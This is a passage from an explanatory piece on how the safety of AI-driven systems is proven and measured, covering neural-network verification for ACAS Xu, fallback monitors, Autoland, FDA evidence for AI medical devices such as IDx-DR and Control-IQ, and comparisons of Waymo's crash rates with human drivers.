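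Each network has 300 units that compute max(0, x). A unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, so a proof that considered every combination would have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver that avoids most of these cases. It works out what the other constraints imply and splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to.

One property concerned an intruder straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Reluplex proved that none of the 42 networks to which the property applied would choose "clear of conflict" for any input in the specified range. It also found an input for which one network violated a different property. Finding such an input helps engineers correct the network.

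The proof, however, covers only intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, at high speeds and almost exactly ahead. It also covers only one instruction at one moment, whereas avoiding a collision takes a series of instructions. The stress tests of ACAS X had already shown that a good instruction can become a bad one before the pilot follows it.

In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran examined whether the ACAS Xu networks would keep aircraft apart. Even assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each instruction instantly, and an intruder that flies straight, they found situations in which the aircraft collided. The earlier proofs were correct, but nobody had proved that the networks would prevent collisions.

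A proof may also be based on slightly different arithmetic from that of the onboard computer. Reluplex and many later solvers model a network's arithmetic with real numbers, but computers round their results. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used such errors to construct slightly altered pictures that image classifiers labelled wrongly, although a solver had proved that no such pictures existed.

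Ordinary flights would seldom produce such contrived inputs. Engineers can also require a margin larger than any possible rounding error, or verify the onboard computer's exact arithmetic. But the attack shows that a proof about an idealised network doesn't automatically apply to the program on the aircraft.

Solvers have improved greatly since 2017. They can now verify usually narrow properties of image networks with millions of parameters, but the models that drive cars can have billions. Conventional code is a better candidate for a complete proof, but such proofs used to take a huge amount of labor. The proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines, took roughly 20 person-years.

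AI systems now write proofs that a computer can check line by line, which removes much of that labour. Regulators wouldn't need to trust the AI, because a small checking program can reject any faulty step. EASA suggests that a tool may not need its own approval if its users fully and independently verify what it produces, and a proof checker seems well suited to that verification. People still have to choose the statement to prove and make sure it means what they intended. At Warsaw, a proof that took less work would still only have confirmed that the software waited for both wheels.

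### Why no proof covers "recognise every pedestrian"

The ACAS Xu property can be written as inequalities because "straight ahead" is a range of angles. To prove that a car recognises every pedestrian, someone would have to define the set of all camera images that contain a pedestrian, and no one has a formula for that set. Developers train networks to recognise pedestrians because they can't write down the rule.

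Verifiers usually prove a smaller claim, *local robustness*. For example, they take one photograph of a pedestrian and show that the network still detects the person if every pixel becomes slightly lighter or darker. The proof covers an enormous number of images, but they all look like the same photograph. If the pedestrian turns sideways or opens an umbrella, many pixels change by more than the proof allows, so it doesn't cover the new image.

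A million such proofs for a million photographs would still leave gaps between them, and nobody could prove that the photographs include every kind of pedestrian. Similarly, a solver might show that a network reads the worker's stop sign correctly at every brightness in a certain range, but it can't show that the car will recognize when a hand on the pole means "wait" unless someone first defines that signal in terms of pixels.

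Engineers can sometimes avoid having to define a pedestrian by using a requirement that is simpler to measure, such as "Do not hit anything taller than 20 centimetres". A laser sensor measures distance directly, and a proof about the software that uses those measurements is feasible. The proof would still depend on the sensor detecting a person in dark clothing in heavy rain, which engineers have to establish by testing.

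### A simple monitor that can overrule the network

Sifakis says that safety-critical systems need a failure rate of around one failure per 100 million hours, which AI components alone cannot currently guarantee. The common workaround is to add a simple monitor, like the one Koopman and Wagner proposed for cars. The monitor has to take over while its emergency action can still succeed, so its designers must calculate the latest moment at which it can intervene.

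Consider a monitor that prevents a car from hitting stationary objects. If the car travels at speed v, the monitor takes time t to apply the brakes, and the brakes slow the car at a rate a, the car needs a distance of

vt + v²/(2a)

to stop. At 25 miles per hour, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 6 metres per second squared, that is about 13 metres. The monitor brakes whenever an object is about to come closer than that. A few pages of mathematics can prove that the car then stops in time, whatever the neural network wanted to do.

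The proof assumes that the brakes work as specified, that the object stays where it is and that the monitor has detected it. A child who runs out eight metres ahead violates the second assumption. If the monitor gets its list of objects from the same neural network that it is supposed to check, it will miss any pedestrian the network misses. An independent sensor helps, but the hardest part of the safety claim is then showing that this sensor detects objects reliably.

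A stricter monitor would catch more dangers but also intervene more often when nothing is wrong. At the roadworks, it could keep the car slow enough to stop within half the distance it can see, leaving the other half for an oncoming driver to stop in. That would make a head-on collision less likely, but a monitor that brakes hard for every doubtful shape on a freeway would cause rear-end collisions. Its designers have to show that missed and needless interventions are both rare enough.

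ACAS Xu suits this approach unusually well because the original table still exists. In 2021, Mathieu Damour and colleagues proposed a hybrid in which the neural networks give the advice wherever a proof shows that they agree closely enough with the table, and the aircraft carries the relevant parts of the table for other situations. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) considers such safety nets as a more general way to certify neural networks. A car has no trustworthy table of correct driving, so its fallback is usually to brake or pull over.

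### One tested channel and one that may be perfect

Engineers who add a monitor need to know how much safer it makes the whole system. They can't simply multiply the failure rates of two programs that tend to fail together. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby worked out when multiplying is valid, and Burns and Littlewood restate that argument in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*.

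Channel A is the complicated system, which engineers test to estimate its probability of failure on a demand. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail. The assessor estimates the probability that it is *not* perfect. The probability that both channels fail on a demand is then at most

P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

The probability that A fails can be multiplied by the probability that B contains a fault because whether B contains one was settled when its programmers finished it, before today's situation arose. If A fails today, the situation is probably difficult, so another merely reliable program would be more likely to fail too, but the difficulty can't put a fault into a program that has none. The result is also cautious because it assumes that if B has a fault, it fails every time A does.

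In Littlewood's example, where A fails on one demand in 10,000, the product was one in a million. That number averages two possibilities: a 99% chance that B is perfect and the system never fails, and a 1% chance that B is faulty and the system may be no better than A alone. Every vehicle in a fleet would carry the same B, so a regulator who accepts one in a million also accepts a 1% chance that the entire fleet fails up to 100 times as often.

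The two estimates may also be wrong for the same reason. An engineer who misunderstood the task could be too optimistic about both channels. Burns and Littlewood think this danger is small when the failure is a program finishing its calculation too late. Engineers estimate A's running time by measuring it, which can miss the slowest case. They calculate an upper limit for B from its code and a model of the processor, which usually overestimates the time but should never underestimate it. Because the methods are so different, an error in one is little evidence of an error in the other.

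The argument assumes that the deadlines are correct. An assessor of a driverless car would need a similar assumption about what the monitor has to prevent. The requirement "brake before reaching a detected object" is simple enough that the monitor might meet it perfectly. But if the sensors miss a pedestrian, the monitor can meet that requirement and still not brake.

### An autopilot for emergencies only

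Garmin's Autoland shows how a narrow purpose can make approval easier. In 2020 the FAA certified it for the Piper M600, a small turboprop that a single pilot can fly. If the pilot collapses, a passenger can start the system by pressing a button, and it can also start automatically when the pilot stops responding. It selects an airport based on weather, fuel and runway length, reports its actions to air traffic control, lands the plane and stops the engine.

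Autoland's failure rate matters only when someone needs the system. Suppose that once in a million flight hours, a pilot becomes unable to fly and nobody aboard can take over, and that Autoland fails in one out of 100 such emergencies. This would cause one crash in 100 million flight hours. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in 100, testers need about 300 successful landings in a row, which is practical. The landings have to represent real emergencies, including those in bad weather.

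Autoland is also judged against a worse alternative than a robotaxi is. If the pilot is incapacitated, passengers who can't fly would probably die without Autoland, so even a system that failed one time in ten would save most of them. A robotaxi operates on every mile and replaces drivers who would nearly always have arrived safely.

Autoland also avoids the pedestrian problem. It finds the runway using satellite navigation and stored maps, and it relies on air traffic controllers to keep other aircraft away, whereas a car has no one to clear the street for it.

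Although Autoland is meant only for emergencies, it could cause an accident if it took control from a healthy pilot near a mountain. Its makers therefore have to show that this is very unlikely, and the pilot can switch the system off. On December 20, 2025, a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure on a flight in Colorado, and Autoland engaged automatically. The two pilots could have landed the aircraft themselves, but they left the system on, and it landed the plane near Denver. This was Autoland's first complete landing in a real emergency.

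## Clinical trials and later monitoring of medical devices

Clinical trials of medical devices often enrol a few hundred people, about the same as the number of landings needed to test Autoland. A trial of that size is large enough to measure how well a device usually works, but too small to measure how often it causes a rare disaster, so regulators also rely on monitoring after the device goes on sale.

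### Three routes to the American market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. AI devices reach the market by three main routes, which require very different evidence. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) reports how many of the 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list of AI devices up to June 2026 came through each route.

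| Route | Kind of device | What the maker must show | AI authorisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | High risk, such as devices that sustain life | Enough valid scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective | 21 (1.3%) |
| De Novo classification | Low or moderate risk, with no similar device on the market | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and benefits that probably outweigh the risks | 40 (2.5%) |
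| 510(k) clearance | Usually moderate risk, with a similar earlier device | Substantial equivalence to that earlier device | 1,553 (96.2%) |

FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* calls premarket approval the most stringent route for medical devices. Makers submit results from laboratory studies and clinical investigations, including complaints and device failures. According to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, the agency can refuse a new kind of device simply because the data are insufficient, so a maker can't get it accepted just by pointing out that nobody has shown it to be dangerous.

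A 510(k) application compares the new device with a *predicate*, a device already legally marketed. The two need not be identical, and the predicate may no longer be on sale, according to FDA's *How to Find and Effectively Use Predicate Devices*. A device authorized through De Novo can also become a predicate. In 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for software that alerts stroke teams to a suspected blocked artery in the brain. Alshahrani found 85 later clearances in the same product category, from 27 groups of manufacturers.

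The 510(k) route is standard for moderate-risk devices of every kind, so its large share isn't in itself a sign of weak oversight, as Alshahrani points out. But similarity to an earlier device is a weaker argument for learned software than for a scalpel, because two neural networks can have the same purpose and similar average scores yet fail on different patients. Few makers check for this with prospective testing, which follows newly recruited patients instead of reusing old records. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* examined the documents for 717 radiology devices and found such testing for only 33.

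### A diagnosis without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can lead to blindness. Early treatment helps, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. IDx-DR is software that lets an ordinary clinic do the screening. A staff member photographs both retinas, and the software reports whether the patient has more than mild disease, so no doctor has to check the pictures. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR through the De Novo route, making it the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine.

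*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care practices. The system's maker, IDx, paid for the trial, so the precautions against bias matter. A contractor locked the software before the trial began and kept the results from the company until the end. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye operated the system after four hours of training. A professional photographer then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes, and three expert readers graded them without knowing what the software had reported.

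The trial's two main measures were *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease whom the software catches, and *specificity*, the share of people without it whom the software clears. Abràmoff and colleagues had discussed goals of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity with the FDA in advance. Of the 819 people with usable results, 198 had the disease, and the software caught 173 of them. After a correction for the extra high-risk patients recruited partway through, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%.

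Both figures exceeded their goals, but the trial didn't establish that the true sensitivity is above 85%, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%. The software comfortably passed the formal statistical test, which used lower thresholds of 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity.

An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory image set. Abràmoff and colleagues expected a lower figure in clinics, partly because newly trained staff take worse photographs and partly because the experts in the trial had better images to judge from. In earlier studies, eye doctors using the usual examination method caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading standard. Those doctors saw different patients, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the trial's sensitivity of 87% is good.

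The software also gave no result for 33 people because their photographs weren't good enough, and 10 of them had the disease. A device that treated "no result" as "no disease" would send those people home. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, tells clinics to retest such patients at once or refer them to an eye specialist.

The software missed the disease in 25 people, but the FDA reasoned that retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a later screening may catch it. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian can hit them before anyone can correct the error.

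### What 900 patients can rule out

Abràmoff and colleagues measured accuracy and did not report a count of harms. Suppose someone had followed all 900 participants and found no serious harm from the device. The 3/λ rule, which medical statisticians call the *rule of three*, would exclude only rates of serious harm above 3 in 900, or about 1 in 300. If a million people used the device each year, a rate just under that limit would mean more than 3,000 serious harms annually.

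The same arithmetic applies to small groups within the trial. IDx-DR caught all 16 participants with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage. That is reassuring, but software that misses one such patient in six would have about a 5% chance of catching all 16.

To exclude a harm that affects more than 1 person in 10,000, a trial would need 30,000 participants and no cases. Few device trials are nearly that large. A trial of 900 people was reasonable for IDx-DR because taking photographs does almost no physical harm and the main danger, a missed diagnosis, is common enough to measure. The same number would be much less reassuring for a machine that can kill someone with one mistake, as the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine did in the 1980s.

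### A pump that sets its own doses

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin all the time, and too much can be as dangerous as too little. An automated insulin system has a sensor under the skin that measures glucose every few minutes, a program that predicts where glucose is heading, and a pump that the program controls. Unlike IDx-DR, it acts on the body day and night, usually without anyone checking its individual decisions.

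Sue Brown and colleagues tested one such system, Control-IQ, in a randomised trial published in 2019. They assigned 112 people to the automated system and 56 to a pump and sensor that left the dosing decisions to the patient. After 26 weeks, the automated group was spending 71% of the time in the target glucose range, up from 61%, while the other group stayed at 59%. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low glucose. One person in the automated group developed ketoacidosis, a life-threatening condition caused by too little insulin, after the insulin tubing failed.

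The trial is strong evidence of the benefit because it assigned people to systems at random, but it is weak evidence about rare harms because the 112 people used the system for only 56 years combined. The absence of severe lows rules out only rates above about one per 19 years of use. The single case of ketoacidosis is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one per 10 years of use to one per 2,200.

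Average performance can also obscure dangerous failures. Six hours of dangerously low glucose could kill a patient, but it is only 0.14% of a 26-week trial and would barely change their time in range. The system's fallbacks therefore matter as much as its average performance. If the sensor stops sending readings, the pump can't safely keep giving the last dose it calculated, which might have been large. It can't safely switch off either, because a person with type 1 diabetes can develop ketoacidosis within hours without insulin. So Control-IQ returns to a basic rate programmed in advance and alerts the user. A driverless car has the same problem when a part breaks, because it may not be safe to keep driving or to stop.

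A wrong reading is harder to handle than a missing one. I.M. Matters' *First AI device approved to detect diabetic retinopathy* (2018) also covers the FDA's authorisation of the Dexcom G6, the sensor used in Brown's trial. Two studies with 324 participants compared its readings with laboratory tests and reported no serious adverse events. The remaining risk was that someone would act on an inaccurate reading. FDA reviewers listed the same risk for another sensor, the Eversense. A patient who feels fine may doubt a strange reading and prick a finger to check. A program that receives a falsely high reading may give more insulin, unless its designers have limited the dose or programmed it to recognise implausible jumps.

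The ketoacidosis case shows another gap. When the tubing fails, the pump may record a dose that never reached the body. The software can detect rising glucose and order more insulin, but sending it through the same tubing won't help. The last fallback is for a person to notice the problem, change the tubing and inject insulin by hand. Trial participants have training and regular contact with researchers, so they may be better at this than later users. The FDA has asked makers of infusion pumps to address such hazards in a safety case.

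### When a model moves to another hospital

A trial takes place at particular sites, with particular staff and equipment, so a trial at a few sites could easily miss how much performance varies from place to place. Performance varied in this way for a model built by Epic, an electronic health records company, to warn hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals adopted the model without a trial like the one for IDx-DR, so it is not an example of a good trial failing.

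The usual score for such models is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than random guessing. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found 0.63. At the alert level they studied, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

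*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that tests of the sepsis model elsewhere gave AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The paper also criticises the common practice of judging the model by a single score for each patient, such as the highest during their stay. A score that peaks after doctors have started treatment can improve the model's results without helping anyone.

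Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version used the same fixed formula everywhere, whereas the second trains on each hospital's own data. The second version performs better, with AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covers 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. But its performance still varied considerably between institutions, and it produced a great many alerts, most of them false. Staff who see too many false alerts may start to ignore the true ones, and an AUC doesn't measure this effect.

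Local training seems to have fixed much of the problem, but it also makes safety harder to prove. Each hospital now runs a somewhat different model, so a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence about how the model will perform at the next. The study recommends that every hospital check the model on its own patients.

### What recalls reveal

After a device goes on sale, regulators learn about its faults mainly from reports and recalls. A recall often means correcting a device rather than removing it. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported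 for 510(k) devices in general.

After adjusting for specialty, year of clearance and type of company, Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Testing on patients would probably have caught some of the faults beforehand, but a second study makes the link between missing validation and recalls look less certain.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, of which 43 had been recalled. In the raw figures, recalls were again more common among devices without a clinical study (7.8%) than among those with one (2.6%). But recalls were also far more common for software built into hardware (12.1%) than for software alone (2.1%), a difference that Ren and colleagues adjusted for and Lee's team had not. For a typical device with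 no earlier safety reports, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, but the uncertainty around both estimates is much larger than the difference between them.

Ren and colleagues also found that reports about how people used a device were among those most strongly linked to recalls. A test on stored images would miss such problems because nobody uses the device during the test.

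Recalls are a poor measure of harm because they count only the faults that somebody noticed. In Lee's data, publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another possible explanation is that their devices have more users, who find more faults. If both the software and the radiologist miss a tumour, there may be no report at all. Alshahrani cites an analysis of 943 incident reports on AI devices. The reports left out so much context that it was hard to tell whether the AI had contributed to the incidents.

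### Approving updates in advance

A trial tests one version of the software. The FDA's original authorisation of IDx-DR included a protocol defining which changes were large enough to need a new application. In 2021 the FDA cleared an updated version through the 510(k) route. According to Innolitics, the manufacturer supplied no new clinical data and relied on the original trial and on software and usability tests. Relying on the original trial is sensible for a new screen layout, but it would be much less so for a retrained network.

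A *predetermined change control plan* lets a maker get planned updates approved along with the device. The FDA published guidance on these plans in December 2024, and National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) dates the current version to August 18, 2025. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test each one, and the risks they bring. The maker can then release the updates it covers without a new application for each, though other changes may still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

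Suppose the maker of a retina program plans to retrain it every year on more photographs. The plan might require each new version to reach a sensitivity of 85% on a sealed set of test images. A version that passes can go to clinics. The maker has to apply again if it wants the program to diagnose glaucoma as well.

This plan handles updates better than starting again from zero or trusting every new version, but it depends on a test that can detect when a new version is worse. With 198 diseased patients in the test set, as in the IDx-DR trial, chance typically moves the measured sensitivity by about 2.4 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a real drop of 3 points. Comparing the old and new versions on the same images would help, but not if those images were reused year after year, because developers gradually learn what passes.

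The FDA's broader guidance on AI devices, which covers them from design to monitoring after release, is still a draft, issued in January 2025. An earlier list of FDA priorities had put the final version in the second tier. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it is now among the top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The agency also plans draft guidance on generative AI. In August 2026, it asked for public comments on how to assess generative AI devices and monitor them in use (FDA, 2026).

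### Why nobody runs such a trial on the road

A taxi company could in principle copy Brown's trial. It would randomly assign passengers who agreed to take part to a robotaxi or a human driver, which would balance the routes, the weather and the time of day between the two groups. But by RAND's figures, showing a 20% reduction in injuries takes 161 million miles. At five miles a ride, that is 32 million robotaxi rides, or about 80 weeks of Waymo's entire service at 400,000 rides a week. The trial would also need a similar number of rides with human drivers. Both numbers would have to be higher still, because RAND's calculation assumes that the human injury rate is already known. The software would also change many times during the trial.

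Randomising passengers would also leave out many of the people at risk, such as pedestrians and other drivers, who would be exposed to the taxis without having agreed to take part. In an insulin trial, a mistake in the dose harms only the patient, who has agreed to take part.

The IDx-DR trial didn't need randomisation, because every patient had both the software's diagnosis and the experts'. This works when there is a correct answer to compare with, as when three readers can look at a retina and vote. Experts would agree that the car approaching the worker with the stop sign must not drive into oncoming traffic, but it could reasonably stop early, creep forward or leave extra room, and each choice changes what happens next. No one can list every acceptable action in advance. Medicine doesn't always have a clear answer either, because doctors use several definitions of some conditions, such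 as sepsis, and a model can score differently under each.

The inputs to IDx-DR are also easier to control than what a self-driving car encounters. The label limits the device to adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and to photographs from one model of camera. A clinic can check all of this before it starts. An operational design domain can limit a car to certain streets and weather, but it can't control which people and objects turn up there.

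Robotaxi companies can detect failures more easily than hospitals can. Their cars record every trip, and a collision is usually obvious immediately, whereas a patient whose retinopathy diagnostic software missed may not find out for years.

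## Crash records of driverless fleets

Waymo drove 271.3 million driverless miles, which it calls *rider-only miles*, through June 2026. Those miles include fatal crashes, so Waymo doesn't pass RAND's test of driving without a death. But they are enough to compare more common kinds of crash directly with those of human drivers.

### Waymo's own comparison

Waymo publishes percentages and the number of crashes it estimates its cars have avoided. The approximate counts in this table follow from those figures.

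| Kind of crash | Human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |

The comparison includes crashes regardless of fault. Three months earlier, Waymo (2026) reported nearly identical reductions of 94%, 82% and 82% over 220 million miles.

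The 95% reduction is based on about three crashes, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 85% to 99%. Waymo also leaves a crash out of this category if it can't get the police report. If three of the omitted crashes caused serious injuries, including them would double the count and lower the reduction to 90%. The other two categories contain many more crashes, so a few missing cases would hardly change their figures.

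The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. For rear-end crashes, the numbers were 88 and 169. A car that drives cautiously can often avoid a driver who runs a red light, but it can do little to avoid being hit from behind while stopped.

### How the human benchmark is built

The *human benchmark* is the human drivers' crash rate to which a fleet's is compared. Waymo calculates it from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the areas where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, where its cars have driven relatively little.

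It then counts vehicles involved in crashes instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle for every 100 miles driven. A robotaxi company counts a crash whenever one of its cars is involved, so the fair comparison is with the human rate per vehicle. For the whole United States in 2022, there were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. RAND's human rate counted crashes, so using it here would make a robotaxi fleet look nearly twice as bad as it should.

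Some streets are more dangerous than others, so Waymo gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It also corrects for unreported crashes. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate by 0.68. This raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers by almost half.

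Without that last correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%, so most of the reduction doesn't depend on it. Leaving the correction out would be unfair to Waymo, though, because the company has to report every alleged injury. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries, so those comparisons probably favour the human drivers.

### The insurance institute's study

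Waymo accounts for the crashes that people failed to report by adding them to the human total. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, instead removed robotaxi crashes that an ordinary driver wouldn't have reported.

The researchers began with 1,692 records that robotaxi companies had filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed repeat reports of the same event and any that weren't crashes on public roads with the automation driving, which left 736. They then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They decided that 159 crashes might have met this test, 64 of which involved Waymo cars without a driver.

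Waymo vehicles had 64 crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). The researchers judged that the Waymo was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes.

The 68% is lower than Waymo's 82% mainly because it includes crashes that only damaged property. For injury crashes, Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction. They didn't know whether anyone was hurt in seven of the Waymo crashes and a larger number of the human drivers' crashes. Counting all of those as injury crashes would lower the reduction to 75%.

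The results appear to differ by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a crash rate 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, a distance over which human drivers would have had 1.9. The true rate there could be anywhere from 87% below the human rate to almost four times as high.

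San Francisco is more puzzling because Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The benchmarks mostly explain this. This table shows how many injury crashes human drivers are involved in per million miles. The middle column applies Waymo's correction for unreported crashes to the IIHS rates.

| City | IIHS, police reports | IIHS, corrected | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.36 | 2.0 | 1.95 |
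| Los Angeles | 1.75 | 2.6 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.44 | 2.1 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.28 | 1.9 | 6.71 |

The IIHS and Waymo benchmarks for human drivers nearly match in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is more than three times as high. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gave more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive. Comparing drivers on the same streets is better in principle, but much of the San Francisco result then depends on Waymo's weighting. Against the IIHS benchmark, Waymo's current injury rate in San Francisco would be 64% below the human rate instead of 90%.

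The study's method was independent of Waymo, but its mileage data came from the company. Teoh and Kidd had also helped write guidelines for such comparisons with Waymo researchers. Still, two quite different ways of handling unreported crashes gave nearly the same result for injuries, so an error in either is unlikely to explain it.

### What two deaths can show

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately. *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) counts two fatal crashes in Waymo's first 127 million miles. One happened in San Francisco in January 2025, when a Tesla travelling at 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars at a red light and killed someone in one of them. The victim's car then bumped an empty Waymo, according to *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026). In the other crash, a motorcyclist in Arizona ran into the back of a Waymo that was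 turning into a parking lot, and the collision threw him in front of another car.

Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that Waymo's record of two deaths in 127 million miles is worse than the American average of one in about 80 million, and the death rate on those figures is 26% higher. If there have been no more deaths since, the same method would put Waymo 41% below the average at 271.3 million miles. A comparison that can change this much in nine months is too unstable to show whether Waymo is safer or more dangerous than the average.

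At the national rate, human drivers would cause about 3.4 deaths in 271.3 million miles. No published count of Waymo's fatal crashes covers the whole distance, but Waymo had about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, so there can have been at most one more fatal crash, not counting any on freeways or without a police report. The 95% interval for Waymo's true death rate is 7% to 213% of the national rate if there were two deaths, and 18% to 259% if there were three.

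The national rate is also the wrong benchmark because it includes rural roads and freeways, and it counts people killed rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes. The San Francisco crash killed one person but involved a line of vehicles. If humans had been driving all of them, each vehicle would still have been involved in a fatal crash, as the Waymo was.

The IIHS data allow a closer comparison. In the cities IIHS studied, 4,895 human drivers were involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles away from freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. By chance, they would have had two or fewer about 6% of the time and three or fewer about 15% of the time. Waymo's record is encouraging, but it falls short of the usual 95% confidence standard.

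Another method divides each death equally among the vehicles in the crash. AGI Friday's *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)* cites an analysis by the journalist Kelsey Piper that found Waymo at least 3.2 times less likely than human drivers to have a fatal crash. People have used the same two deaths to claim both that Waymo is worse than the average driver and that it is more than three times better.

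Koopman estimates that a clear comparison of deaths would need around 2 billion miles. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week and would take about eight more years to reach that total at its current pace. A large difference would show sooner. If Waymo's death count were still three at 400 million miles, human drivers would have that few deaths over the same distance only about 2% of the time. But the count could also rise quickly. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reports a November crash involving two Waymos that left one person with life-threatening injuries.

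### What critics dispute

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues consider it reasonable to compare a robotaxi either with how people actually drive or with how well they could drive, but the two comparisons measure different things. Waymo uses the first because it wants to measure its effect on current road safety. It says nobody has good figures for how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

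A New York report compared Waymo with professional drivers instead. Open Plans produced the report with a research programme at Hunter College and announced it in *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*. Gothamist's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers* says the report found that Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 1.5 times that of the city's for-hire drivers.

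Professional drivers are a sensible benchmark for a taxi service, but this result is weak. Miller points out that the San Francisco crash with the speeding Tesla makes up a third of the case against Waymo. A rate based on three crashes could by chance alone be anywhere from 0.3 to 4.4 times the for-hire rate. Long Branch Mike writes in *Robotaxi NYC safety case doesn’t hold up* that the report also puts for-hire drivers at about 14 times safer than the city's average driver. A difference that large suggests the two groups' crashes weren't counted in the same way, and the researchers mention discrepancies in the city's data.

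Waymo's fleet is also newer than most cars on the road. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims from 25 million miles of Waymo driving with claims from human drivers. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

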